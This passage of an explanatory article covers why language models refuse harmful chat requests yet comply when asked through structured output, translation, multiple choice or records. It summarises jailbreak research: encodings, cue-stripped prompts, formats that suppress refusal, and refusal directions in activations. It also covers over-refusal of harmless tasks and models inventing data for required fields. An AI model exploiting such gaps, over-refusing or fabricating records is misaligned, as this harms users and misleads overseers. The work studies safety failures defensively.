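# Harmful requests inside technical data and simulation tasks, and why safety training can miss them

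## What these requests are and how models learn to refuse

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline requests for harmful material. Most people see these refusals in conversation, but models also do a lot of other work, such as filling in database records, labelling examples and writing inputs for simulations. A model that refuses a harmful question will sometimes produce much the same material when the request is presented as one of these technical tasks.

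A similar pattern appears in a harmless task. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) gave models instructions for building with coloured blocks, and some of the instructions left out a colour or a number. When an instruction said to stack two blocks without naming their colour, Gemini, GPT and Claude models each asked what colour the blocks should be. Of the three models' 168 clarifying questions, 164 were about the missing detail.

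*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026), a preprint by one independent researcher using synthetic items, gave thirteen models the same input and question and changed only the format of the answer. In one task, the models saw a social-media post with its like and reply counts, but not the text of any reply, and were asked how people had reacted. When answering in prose, GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 1 of 40 trials and otherwise said it did not have enough information to answer. When it had to complete a record with a required sentiment field, it invented a reaction in all 40.

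The parallel is inexact. GPT-5.5 declined in prose rather than asking for clarification, and it was largely alone in switching sharply from declining in prose to inventing reactions in the compulsory record. Most of the smaller, freely downloadable models that Usman tested also invented reactions in prose. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, inventing reactions in 55% of its prose answers but refusing to complete the compulsory record every time.

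A model may also fail to ask for clarification when it is in conversation with a user. *Asking but Missing* (2026) covers twelve models that turn plain-language questions into programs for querying data. In its examples, a model asks sensible questions, such as how to break ties, and gets correct answers, but then settles another open point without asking, such as which quantity to rank by. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to incomplete requests into asking, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of having noticed the gap. A model can also reach a confident answer by "silently assigning presumptive values" (*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, 2026).

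A model is more likely to fill in a form without raising a problem if the form has no place to raise it. Usman also ran trials with customer-support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 filled in the compulsory multiple-choice field for the customer's mood in all 20 trials, but in the free-text field for a quotation it wrote that no quotation was available. A model likewise needs a field where it can write a refusal.

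### How safety training works

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. It can then continue almost any passage, but it does not yet reliably decline any request. Safety training later teaches it to decline harmful requests or limit its answers to them. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rule-based rewards and "red teaming", in which testers look for requests that draw out harmful answers.

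In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair harmful requests with suitable refusals and adjust the model's weights to make each refusal more probable after its request. This procedure doesn't give the model a definition of harm, so the model has to generalise from whatever the examples have in common, which may be broader or narrower than the developers intended. As an example of broader generalisation, *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that the reasoning model s1.1-32B declined to translate an English swear word into Spanish after fine-tuning on short, flat refusals.

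In preference training, people compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices so that it can score new responses. Developers then train the main model to produce responses that score well. Unlike training on stock refusals, this teaches the model matters of degree, such as when a partial answer is better than none. Rule-based rewards replace some of the human comparisons with written criteria that an automatic grader applies. Both methods train the model on requests that developers chose to include, so its behaviour on other requests depends on how that training generalises.

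The examples and scores are usually based on a written policy. OpenAI (2025) published a version of its policy, the Model Spec, on 27 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company trains its models to follow the document and evaluates them against it, but does not claim that they already behave as it describes. The text changes often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update on 18 August 2026, mostly about teenagers, false premises and how the model describes its own limits, so the October 2025 version is no longer current.

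In one of the Model Spec's sample refusals, a user asks how to copy a doctor's signature to get an insurance claim approved faster. The recommended response declines, then offers to explain how to appeal an insurer's decision or find a patient advocate. Replying only "Sorry, I can't help with that" counts as a mistake in this case because the user's underlying goal is permissible. OpenAI does recommend that reply for a request to multiply a dangerous pathogen.

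Researchers who count refusals need a stricter definition than polite wording. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) separates direct refusals from indirect ones, in which the model offers an alternative without answering, and counts any direct attempt as an answer, even if it is inaccurate. A garbled translation or a half-finished record is therefore a failed attempt at the task, not a refusal. An apology isn't enough to make a response a refusal either, because, as Chu and colleagues point out, the response may continue with "but" or "however" and supply the harmful content anyway.

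### Where the technical requests come from

Structured output is output that must follow a fixed format. The most familiar format is JSON, a plain-text notation that puts each piece of information in a named field. A developer describes the required fields in a document called a schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains that the format matters because other software reads the result, and a program that expects a date cannot use a paragraph of prose. Its collection of 9,558 schemas, most of them from real software, ranges from website interfaces to the settings files of Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced output that reliably matches a developer's schema, whereas the company's earlier feature had promised only valid JSON. Many providers enforce the match by constrained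 decoding, in which software blocks every next token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the format.

Structured output has many routine uses. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, shows how to extract the title, authors and keywords from a research paper, or the date and participants of an event from a message. Since a refusal may not fit the schema, the system returns it in a separate field that the developer's program can check. But every field within the schema is required, though a developer may allow an explicit empty value, and the guide warns that a model may invent content when the input is unrelated to the schema.

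Sometimes the instructions require a model to fill in a blank, and stopping to ask would be doing the task badly. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests how well models extract information from images, tells them what to put in a required field when the image lacks the information. They should use the schema's default value if it has one. If it doesn't, and the field has a fixed list of options, they should choose the first.

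Data curation means collecting, labelling and completing datasets. An online shop uses it to add missing sizes and materials to its product list. Engineers building a spam filter need thousands of messages labelled as spam or not spam.

Safety research needs curated data too. To build their dataset, Chu and colleagues had a language model draft 100 questions in each of ten categories of harmful content, cut these by hand to 50 per category, and collected five answers to each question. An automatic classifier marked 1,357 of the 2,500 answers as harmful. Two people then checked a random 400 and, after discussing their disagreements, judged all of them harmful. The finished dataset consists entirely of harmful text, but it was built to study how models handle such text, so a dataset's contents do not by themselves show whether the person building it is doing legitimate work.

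Simulation configuration means supplying the characters, parameters or events that a simulation needs before it can run. A traffic engineer sets how many cars reach a junction each minute. A trainer preparing a flood exercise for the emergency services writes a cast of residents and a timeline of rising water. AI researchers configure simulations of people. *Asking What Matters* (2026) has a coding agent put its questions to a simulated user before it starts work. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) removes some of the details from a full description of a picture, rewrites the rest as an ordinary request, and trains a model through simulated exchanges to ask for what is missing. Each simulation of this kind needs an account of what the imaginary person wants, and it is convenient to have a language model write it.

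### How much the model itself adds

The setting says little about what the model contributes. Consider a company with an archive of support tickets:

- In a labelling task the model sorts supplied text. It reads each ticket and marks it as a complaint, a question or a thank-you.
- In a transforming task the model rewrites supplied text, for example by translating the tickets from Portuguese into English.
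- In a generating task the model writes new text of its own, such as 200 invented tickets for trying out new software.

All of these tasks could be presented as data curation and return JSON. Even the same blank field can require either transforming or generating, depending on the input. Filling in a "summary" field is transforming if the model has the article's full text, but generating if it has only the title, because it must then supply the substance from what it learned in training.

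The distinction matters because of uplift, meaning how much an output adds to what a person could already do without the model. Someone who asks for a label already has the text, unlike someone who asks for new text, who may have nothing. Uplift is harder to judge when the model transforms text, since a translation adds no new facts but may make a document usable to someone who could not use it before. Chu and colleagues sort their tasks on a similar principle, with translation, polishing and summarising at one end and writing on a topic from the model's own knowledge at the other. A mixed group between them covers extending, explaining or making a story out of supplied text. A request to "complete" a document often belongs in that middle group, and judging it requires checking how much of the document already existed.

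OpenAI's Model Spec draws a similar line. It forbids the model to generate restricted content, such as detailed instructions for dangerous activities, but makes an exception for certain transformations of content the user has supplied. No other context justifies an exception, including a historical or informational purpose. Sexual content involving minors stays forbidden even as a transformation. Models can also refuse legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) examines this over-refusal in tasks that include sentiment analysis, translation and message drafting, so it can affect both labelling and transformation tasks.

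### Planted instructions and disguised requests

Two other problems look similar. The first is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a document or web page to hijack a model that reads it. The Model Spec gives the example of a spam filter that reads a comment advertising a cryptocurrency, with a note to language models claiming that the comment is not spam. The filter should still mark it as spam. OpenAI's general rule is that text in quotation marks, JSON or similar formatting has no authority unless someone with authority grants it. This rule protects the person who set the task from outsiders, but it does not help when that person openly asks, in their own words, for a harmful record.

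These requests can also be confused with requests written in code or cipher. A person may scramble a request so that a filter, or the model's own training, misses what it means. Under the Model Spec, disallowed content in a model's output counts as the same content given directly, even if it is written backwards, enciphered or translated. A technical request can be worded plainly, and anyone who can read the field names can see what belongs in the fields. It differs from a direct request in its task framing, which is the kind of work the request appears to be.

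If the meaning is in plain view, another possible explanation for why the model complies is incomplete training. OpenAI concedes that training "can never fully cover the space of all possible behaviors" and that a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. If so, a model that saw refusals mainly in conversation may have learned to refuse only conversational questions, and more varied examples should help.

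Another explanation is that the demand to complete the format competes inside the model with its tendency to refuse. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B almost never refused multiple-choice versions of hazardous questions, including those they refused in open form. If so, extra safety training examples might help less than hoped, as long as the format still worked against refusal.

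Much of the compliance may also need no fixing. OpenAI wants its models to refuse to give tips on getting away with shoplifting but to tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, and it accepts that the second answer can help a thief. A safety team's dataset or an emergency planner's scenario may deserve the same treatment. So when a model refuses a question and then completes the record, the cause could be a gap in its training or a conflict inside the model, or completing the record could often be the right answer.

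## The view that safety training covered too few kinds of task

Suppose a film website trains a model not to give away endings. Every training example pairs a visitor's question with a polite refusal. An editor then asks the model for a database record of a thriller, with fields for the director, running time and plot. The model has learned how the film ends and how to fill in a record, but its training included no records that leave out the ending, so it writes out the whole plot.

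Harmful requests may get past safety training in the same way. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave this explanation its usual name, mismatched generalisation. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A model's general training uses a much larger and more varied body of text than its safety training.
2. The model therefore has many abilities that no safety example touches.
3. Its training in following instructions carries over to those abilities, but its training in refusal may not.
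4. When a harmful request relies on one of those abilities, the model can do what the request asks and has little learned tendency to refuse.

Wei and colleagues mention unusual output formats, including JSON, among the abilities that safety training had not explored.

The claim that refusal generalizes less broadly than ability needs the most support, since a model might in principle learn both equally broadly. Wei and colleagues support it partly by comparing a smaller model with a larger one. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually could not understand requests in a particular text encoding, but GPT-4 could, and it answered some harmful requests in that encoding that it refused in plain English. They concluded from this that larger models and more data would not solve the problem on their own, because each generation brings new abilities for safety training to cover.

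They also cite signs that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Claude refused nearly every harmful request presented as role play, while GPT-4 answered many of them. But Claude still answered harmful requests in other forms, and it even refused a harmless role-play request. Under the argument, one would expect these results if Claude had learned to refuse a form of request more than a kind of harm.

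Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their explanation only indirectly, because both companies kept their training data private. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described their explanation as a prominent hypothesis and said that researchers did not understand well enough why safeguards fail. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues likewise say that a key mechanism is the failure of safety training to carry over between inputs with the same meaning.

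Wei and colleagues' main example is encoded text, which is strange enough that safety trainers could easily have overlooked it. It also differs from the requests at issue here, because JSON records are common and anyone can read them. Human languages are a closer parallel, since a harmful request in Swahili is plain to a Swahili speaker. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of research on languages with few resources for training models, reports that safety training in English does not transfer reliably to other languages.

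### What the training data contained

The claim about data is easier to check for older models than for current ones. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. The dataset is a public collection of human preferences from 2022 that developers have used to train more than 200 models.

Anthropic built the dataset by having crowdworkers chat with a model. For the helpful portion, about 73% of the data, the workers asked for advice or assistance and chose the more helpful reply from each pair. For the harmless portion, Anthropic gave them no definition of harm. They tried to draw out harmful replies and identified the more harmful one in each pair.

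The two portions cover very different subjects. Frequent words in the helpful portion include "oregano" and "squash", while the harmless portion contains many slurs and words related to crime. When the auditors grouped the workers' attempts to provoke the model, they found topics such as theft, privacy, drugs and harmful pranks, along with a group of irrelevant questions, such as what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup.

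The auditors read 400 conversations to develop categories, then hand-labelled about 4,200 of the 42,000 preferred conversations in the harmless portion. They found only 11.8% acceptable, because the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. In another 44.5%, the model avoided harm only by failing, for instance by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the workers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse. Only one person labelled each conversation, so these shares depend on individual judgement.

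To see what a model learns from this material, Chehbouni and colleagues took three older models that had not had extensive safety training. They trained one version of each on the helpful portion alone and another on the full dataset. They then tested all the versions on XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with safe ones that sound harmful.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused: helpful data only | Harmful prompts refused: full data | Safe prompts refused: helpful data only | Safe prompts refused: full data |
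|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 61.2% | 0.1% | 33.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4% | 44.2% | 0.1% | 16.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0% | 62.5% | 0.1% | 26.0% |

So the full dataset did teach refusal, though many of the refusals were responses to safe prompts. The figures probably overstate real refusals, because the auditors counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". After training on the full data, GPT-2 also apologised more often for not understanding the question, which is a failed attempt to answer rather than a refusal.

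The models also picked up misleading cues. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of safe prompts containing the term "African American", but 20% of those containing "older". When the auditors removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, GPT-2's refusal of safe XSTest prompts fell from 34% to 23%. If a model can tie refusal to a word that happens to be common in the harmless portion, it could also tie refusal to the conversational setting that all of these examples share, though the auditors didn't test this.

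They also did not sort the conversations by kind of task, so the audit gives no count of translations or database records. *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined several public safety datasets of the time, including Anthropic's collection of 38,961 red-teaming prompts and BeaverTails, a large set of labelled questions and answers. It reports that all of them came from chat or question-and-answer settings. So the claim that safety examples covered few kinds of task looks sound for public data up to 2023.

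Current training is harder to judge from outside. Chu and colleagues say that existing methods mainly target openly harmful tasks and harmful text that a model produces from its own knowledge, and were not designed to examine harmful material that a user supplies. Their claim describes the field in March 2026 and is not based on an inspection of any company's training set.

*Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) complicates the sharp division between broad general training and narrow safety training. It tested base models, which have not yet had instruction or safety training, on 200 direct harmful requests. The Qwen base model refused 97.5%, the LLaMA model 47.5% and Ministral 29.5%. The study's explanation is that developers may now filter the general training text for safety or add safety examples to it. If so, models start learning to refuse earlier than Wei and colleagues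 assumed. But these requests were also direct, and refusal learned from general text could be just as narrow as refusal learned later.

### The same text under different tasks

Fu, Li and colleagues also tested whether the task affects how often a model will process the same harmful text. They asked Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, to perform ordinary language tasks on a varied set of 1,000 harmful documents. The model summarised 31.6% of them, answered a question about 10.2% and translated 10.1% into Chinese. On 100 of the same documents, Google's Gemini Pro summarised 28 and translated 4. The researchers identified refusals by standard phrases, so these figures measure how often a model went ahead, not how well it did the task.

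The gap between summarising and question answering varied with the documents. Llama-2-7B summarised 34.4% of 1,000 harmful texts from BeaverTails and answered questions about almost as many (30.4%), but translated only 7.7%.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from an imbalance in training. Developers teach models to be useful with examples of many language tasks, including summarising and translating, but concentrate safety training on open questions. Training may therefore push a model towards usefulness more strongly in some tasks than in others. To check this explanation, they compared long harmful documents with short ones, reasoning that safety examples tend to be short. As they expected, the model processed the long documents more often in most tasks.

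Fu and colleagues' explanation does not easily account for translation, however. Llama-2-7B refused translation more than any other task. Yet translation, like summarising, is a standard part of training for usefulness, and the public safety data of the time covered neither task well. If coverage alone explained the results, the model should have translated harmful documents about as readily as it summarised them. Fu and colleagues call their explanation speculation and say they had no direct way to measure the trade-off.

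The earlier study is now mainly of historical interest, because Chu and colleagues' 2026 test of nine models gives a different ranking of tasks. They paired each text in their harmful dataset with nine tasks that were harmless in themselves. On average, translation led to harmful output for 51.2% of the texts, the highest rate of any task, and summarising for 40.0%. The translation rate was 61.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 95.6% for Qwen3. Asking a model to write on the text's topic, mostly from its own knowledge, led to harmful output only 7.1% of the time.

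The two rankings measure different things. Fu and colleagues counted how often a model went ahead with the task, whereas Chu and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation classifier to count harmful outputs. A faithful translation of a harmful text will nearly always be harmful, but a summary can leave out the harmful details. The classifier agreed with human labels only about 80% of the time.

Chu and colleagues' results fit the coverage view in one respect. Tasks that relied on a model's own knowledge were the safest, as expected if safety training concentrates on what a model produces from that knowledge. The newer GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-4 Turbo, producing harmful output in an average of 3.2 of the nine tasks per text, compared with 1.9. Wei and colleagues had warned that newer models might not be safer.

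But some of GPT-5.2's translations may reflect the Model Spec's exception for transforming supplied text rather than a gap in its training. Many of the disputed technical requests ask a model to generate new material, the kind of task where Chu and colleagues found the least harm. Their writing tasks may have been easier to do safely, though, because a model could complete them by writing a harmless post on the topic, while a model asked for a harmful record can't complete the task without writing something harmful.

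### Why standard tests could miss the gap

A model can look very safe if testers only ask it direct questions. When Wei and colleagues made 32 harmful requests without any special framing, GPT-4 refused 94% of them and Claude v1.3 refused them all. Those scores did not show how differently the models would behave when the form of the request changed.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found a similar contrast in two safety-tuned versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. Both were safe in every case where the harmful aim was explicit, but were less reliable when they had to infer the aim from scattered parts of a long text. The safety training also raised the share of harmless prompts they refused, from 1.6% for the original model to 41.2% for one version and 36.4% for the other. A test of only direct harmful requests would not have revealed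 either problem.

The wording of the tests may matter as well. AdvBench and HarmBench are two widely used lists of harmful requests. Critics of both argued in February 2026 that their prompts contain obvious warning words far more often than real misuse would. Many prompts use words such as "steal", or say outright that the user wants to avoid getting caught. The lists are also repetitive. More than 70% of AdvBench's prompts scored above 0.9 on a measure of similarity to other prompts in the list, and over 11% were near-duplicates.

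To see how much the warning words mattered, the critics compared the original prompts with versions that kept the harmful aim but removed the obvious cues. The models they tested included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the revised prompts, the average compliance rate rose from about 4% to about 88% on AdvBench and from about 11% to about 81% on HarmBench. A language model scored the answers, counting one as compliant only if it was both harmful and of practical use.

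Removing the warning words may not account for all of this very large difference, because the revision also changed other features of the requests. The critics also infer that companies' private tests have the same weakness, since these models score as reasonably safe on both public and private tests. That is plausible, but the critics had not seen the private tests.

If they are right about the public lists, a model that relied on alarming words would refuse harmful technical requests less often than blunt questions, and its scores on AdvBench and HarmBench would not show it. This is because specifications for records and simulations tend to have drier wording. The gap in safety training would then be partly one of vocabulary, and adding more kinds of task would close it only if the new examples also used ordinary working language.

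### What the view predicts

If developers left certain tasks out of safety training, adding refusals for those tasks should make models safer on them and on similar tasks. Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cross-Task Defense* on two older Meta models, Llama-1-7B and Llama-2-7B. They trained each model on harmful documents paired with refusals for a single task, such as summarising, and mixed in 20,000 ordinary examples to keep it useful. Then they measured how often each model processed harmful documents in four other tasks.

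Training Llama 2 to refuse to summarise harmful documents only partly carried over to other tasks. With 10 examples of such refusals, the model still performed the other tasks on 93.5% of harmful documents. With 500 examples, that fell to 38.0%. Adding more didn't help, and with 2,000 the figure was 46.3%.

Training on a wider variety of tasks also helped. The hardest task to protect was correcting the capital letters in a text. After training on 500 refusals for that task alone, Llama 2 still corrected the capitals in 75% of harmful documents. When Fu and colleagues spread the refusals across five tasks instead, it did so for 30%. This is probably the best evidence for the coverage view, because the broader set of examples protected the task better than a set devoted entirely to it.

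The transfer of refusals to other tasks can be misleading on its own. After training on 2,000 refusals for summarising, Llama 1 processed only 22.0% of harmful documents in the other tasks, a lower rate than Llama 2 ever reached. But it also summarised only 28 of 100 harmless news articles, whereas Llama 2 with the same training summarised 98. Much of Llama 1's apparent safety may have come from a general tendency to refuse to process documents, so a fair test of the prediction has to include harmless work in the same format. It would also need newer models and technical formats such as database records, which this experiment did not cover.

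Some evidence counts against the simplest version of the view, in which refusal does not carry over to these tasks at all. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) examines cases in which Llama-3.1-8B refuses legitimate work, such as labelling the sentiment of an alarming sentence. A model that refuses too much in a labelling task has clearly carried refusal over to labelling, but it may be unable to tell which requests within that task deserve a refusal. The coverage view is compatible with this only if the missing training examples are examples of good judgement in each task, including when to help.

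This view would face a more serious problem if models trained on plenty of varied safety examples still stopped refusing when the answer had to fit a rigid format. Epifantsev and colleagues found that two small models almost never refused hazardous questions in multiple-choice form, but this isn't decisive, because the developers may never have trained those models to refuse multiple-choice questions. To test whether the cause is poor coverage or the rigid format itself, researchers could train the models on such refusals, check that they still answer harmless multiple-choice questions, and then test a different rigid format. If refusal improved only for multiple choice, poor coverage would look like a weak explanation.

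The view is also too easy to defend as long as companies keep their training data private. Whenever a model complies with a harmful request in some format, a supporter can say that the training must have lacked examples in that format. To test the view properly, researchers would need to use a model with open training data and identify the missing tasks before measuring refusal on them.

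## The view that the form of the task suppresses refusal

Suppose the film website now trains its model on many database records that leave out the ending. An editor then sends a record with a required "ending" field. The model has learned to withhold endings, but it has also learned to complete records, so it may write the ending anyway.

On this view, requiring a particular kind of answer can suppress refusal, even in a model with broad safety training. An instruction about the format may make the model less likely to refuse, or software may block a refusal that the model would otherwise have written.

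### Measuring refusal inside a model

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, uses 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. Researchers can look for refusal as a pattern across all of these numbers, because no single one represents it.

To find the pattern, they record the activations for some requests that the model refuses and some that it answers. They then average each group and subtract one average from the other:

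r = (1/n) Σ h(x) − (1/m) Σ h(y)

Here h(x) is the list of activations for one of the n refused requests, h(y) is the list for one of the m answered requests, and r is the resulting refusal direction. This method is called difference in means.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compared harmful requests with harmless ones, which is much the same as comparing refused requests with answered ones because the models refused nearly all the harmful ones. Adding the direction to the activations for harmless requests made the models refuse them. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

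Cosine similarity measures how closely the activations for a new request line up with the refusal direction:

cos(h, r) = (h · r) / (|h| × |r|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and the bottom line divides the sum by the arrows' lengths so that only their directions count. The answer is 1 for arrows pointing the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows pointing opposite ways.

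A toy model might have only two activations per token. If they average (5, 2) on requests it refuses and (1, 2) on requests it answers, its refusal direction is the difference, (4, 0). A new request with activations (3, 4) has a cosine with that direction of 12 / (5 × 4), or 0.6. One with activations (0, 5) has a cosine of 0.

Real cosines are usually much smaller. Two random directions of 4,096 numbers each nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. A value of 0.1 can therefore be meaningful, but it has to be compared with the values for clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests.

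### The same questions with and without options

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests hazardous knowledge with 3,668 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In 2026, Epifantsev and colleagues used it to compare multiple-choice and open-ended formats in Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They made an open-ended version of each question by removing the options, which required rewording 830 of the questions.

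They asked Llama each open question ten times and Qwen eight times, and searched the answers for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%. For the multiple-choice version, they told the models to give only a letter and counted a refusal whenever the most probable first token was anything else. They found almost no refusals, even on questions that Llama had refused in most of its open trials. Llama also chose the right letter about as often on those questions as on the ones it never refused.

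To see how this happened, the researchers used a tuned lens, a tool that estimates the model's next-token prediction from the activations at each layer. They used the probability of the word "I" as a sign of refusal in Llama, because "I" began 99.5% of its open refusals and only 1.7% of its other open answers.

With open questions, the probability of "I" rose gradually from about layer 11, and rose further for questions that Llama usually refused. With multiple choice, the probability of "I" stayed near zero, while the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18. The jump looked the same whether or not Llama refused the open version. Qwen's jump came between layers 22 and 25.

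The researchers also measured cosine similarity to the refusal direction at layer 11 of Llama:

| Requests given to Llama-3.1-8B | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests, for reference | about 0.34 |
| WMDP questions it mostly refused, in open form | about 0.11 to 0.12 |
| The same questions as multiple choice | about 0.035 to 0.038 |
| Harmless requests, for reference | about 0.03 |

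In multiple choice, the hazardous questions scored almost as low as harmless requests on this measure. But the signal was fairly weak even without multiple choice, since the open questions that Llama mostly refused scored only about a third as high as the harmful reference requests.

The measure may also be imprecise. Epifantsev and colleagues took the refusal direction from BeaverTails, whose questions differ in subject from WMDP's, a limitation they acknowledge. A direction learned from ordinary questions might also work poorly on a list of options. If so, part of the fall in cosine would come from the layout rather than from weaker refusal.

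The result for Qwen was much weaker. The difference was in the same direction, but the cosines for both formats were close to zero, and the groups of refused questions were small (40 that Qwen answered correctly in multiple choice and 27 that it got wrong). The researchers call this result suggestive.

In another comparison, the instruction to answer with a letter had far more effect than the options themselves. The test used 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple choice. When the prompt listed the options without requiring a bare letter, the probability of "I" stayed between about 0.34 and 0.52. Adding that requirement cut it to about 0.05. Qwen showed the same pattern.

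The instruction to write only a letter makes the study more relevant to data tasks, which often come with an instruction to return only the record. It also makes the result less surprising, because a model cannot obey it and also start a refusal. The finding may mostly reflect how readily these models follow formatting instructions when they have a reason not to.

### Testing for competition

The measurements so far show that refusal is weak when the model is choosing an answer letter, but they don't show that choosing a letter weakens refusal. To test whether it does, Epifantsev and colleagues studied Llama's attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They identified the ten heads that most raised the probabilities of the answer letters, switched them off, and gave the model a separate set of questions.

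The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to about 0.65, while the probability of "I" rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. As a control, the researchers switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers, and both probabilities stayed close to their original values. This suggests that the heads that favour a letter suppress refusal, and that the change was not only due to general damage to the model.

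The effect was small, though. The correct letter was still about 13 times as likely as "I", and only about a third of the probability it lost went to "I". The heads were also in layers 24 to 31, and information passes from earlier layers to later ones, so they cannot explain the low cosine at layer 11. They may help determine which token the model outputs, but something in an earlier layer must cause the weak refusal signal.

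In Qwen, switching off the corresponding heads had less effect on the letter and did not bring refusal back. The researchers therefore limit their causal claim to Llama. The competition found in Llama does not yet fully explain why both models almost never refused in multiple choice.

Comparisons of formats also depend on how researchers score the answers. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models the same test items in open and multiple-choice form, and the models' measured safety changed by about 5 to 20 percentage points. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the models scored 19.6 points better in open form. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open ones, so Gringras attributes the gap to measurement rather than to a change in the models' underlying safety.

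The WMDP study also counted refusals differently in the two formats. Scoring alone probably doesn't explain the gap on questions that Llama refused in most open trials and almost never in multiple choice, but it could more easily explain smaller differences. Gringras found that counting refusals by keywords, instead of using a language model as judge, would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

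### Why the first few words matter

Format might also matter because of how refusals begin. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base models and found that the refusals had very uniform openings. Given 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

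The researchers then took a set of harmful answers and compared the two versions' predictions for each token. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so safety training had mainly changed how the models began their answers.

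Even a model with no safety training can refuse harmful requests if its answer starts with the words of a refusal, because text that begins as a refusal normally continues as one. When Qi and colleagues started the base Llama model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

Training also does little to change how a model behaves after the first few words of an answer. People who write sample refusals decline from the first word, not halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal seldom produces the later parts of a harmful answer, so it gets little correction there. A base model can already continue a long harmful passage, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that standard training then makes only small changes to the later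 tokens.

On the film website, the chance that the model gives away an ending is the chance that it starts retelling the plot multiplied by the chance that it reaches the ending once it has started. Suppose training cuts the first chance from 0.90 to 0.01 but leaves the second at 0.90. The model then gives away the ending 0.9% of the time. If something else makes it start retelling the plot, that figure rises to 90%.

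A required format might suppress refusal. A JSON record begins with a bracket and a field name, so it doesn't open like a refusal. If safety training mostly taught a model to open with a refusal, that training may have much less influence when the format determines how the answer begins.

That last step is an inference, because Qi and colleagues studied conversational answers, not database records. Some evidence also counts against it. In Usman's trials, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every time to complete a compulsory record about reactions it could not see, so a demand for structured output doesn't always prevent refusal. A long record may also contain free-text fields in which the model could decline.

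Safety training can also affect more than the opening of an answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes training that is concentrated in the opening as a known feature of current models, but trains a model to assess a request before answering it. The changes from training then spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that staged training suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training, averaged over three models. A model trained either way should depend less on how its answer begins, though neither result shows how it would handle a database record.

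### When software blocks the answer

Constrained decoding can stop a model from declining even when the model strongly favours doing so. Geng and colleagues describe the procedure as a loop:

1. The software works out which next tokens would keep the output valid.
2. The model gives a score to every possible next token.
3. The software removes the invalid tokens.
4. It picks a token from those that remain, adds it to the output and starts again.

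*ExtractBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer a structured-output mode that works this way.

Suppose a local-history database has a field for the year of a town's first kite festival. The field accepts only a year, but the town has never held a kite festival. The model gives the correct answer, "none", a probability of 0.90, 1987 a probability of 0.06, and 1988 a probability of 0.04. For simplicity, each answer is a single token.

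The software blocks "none" because it isn't a year. The two years have a combined probability of 0.10, so the software divides each by 0.10 to make the total 1 again:
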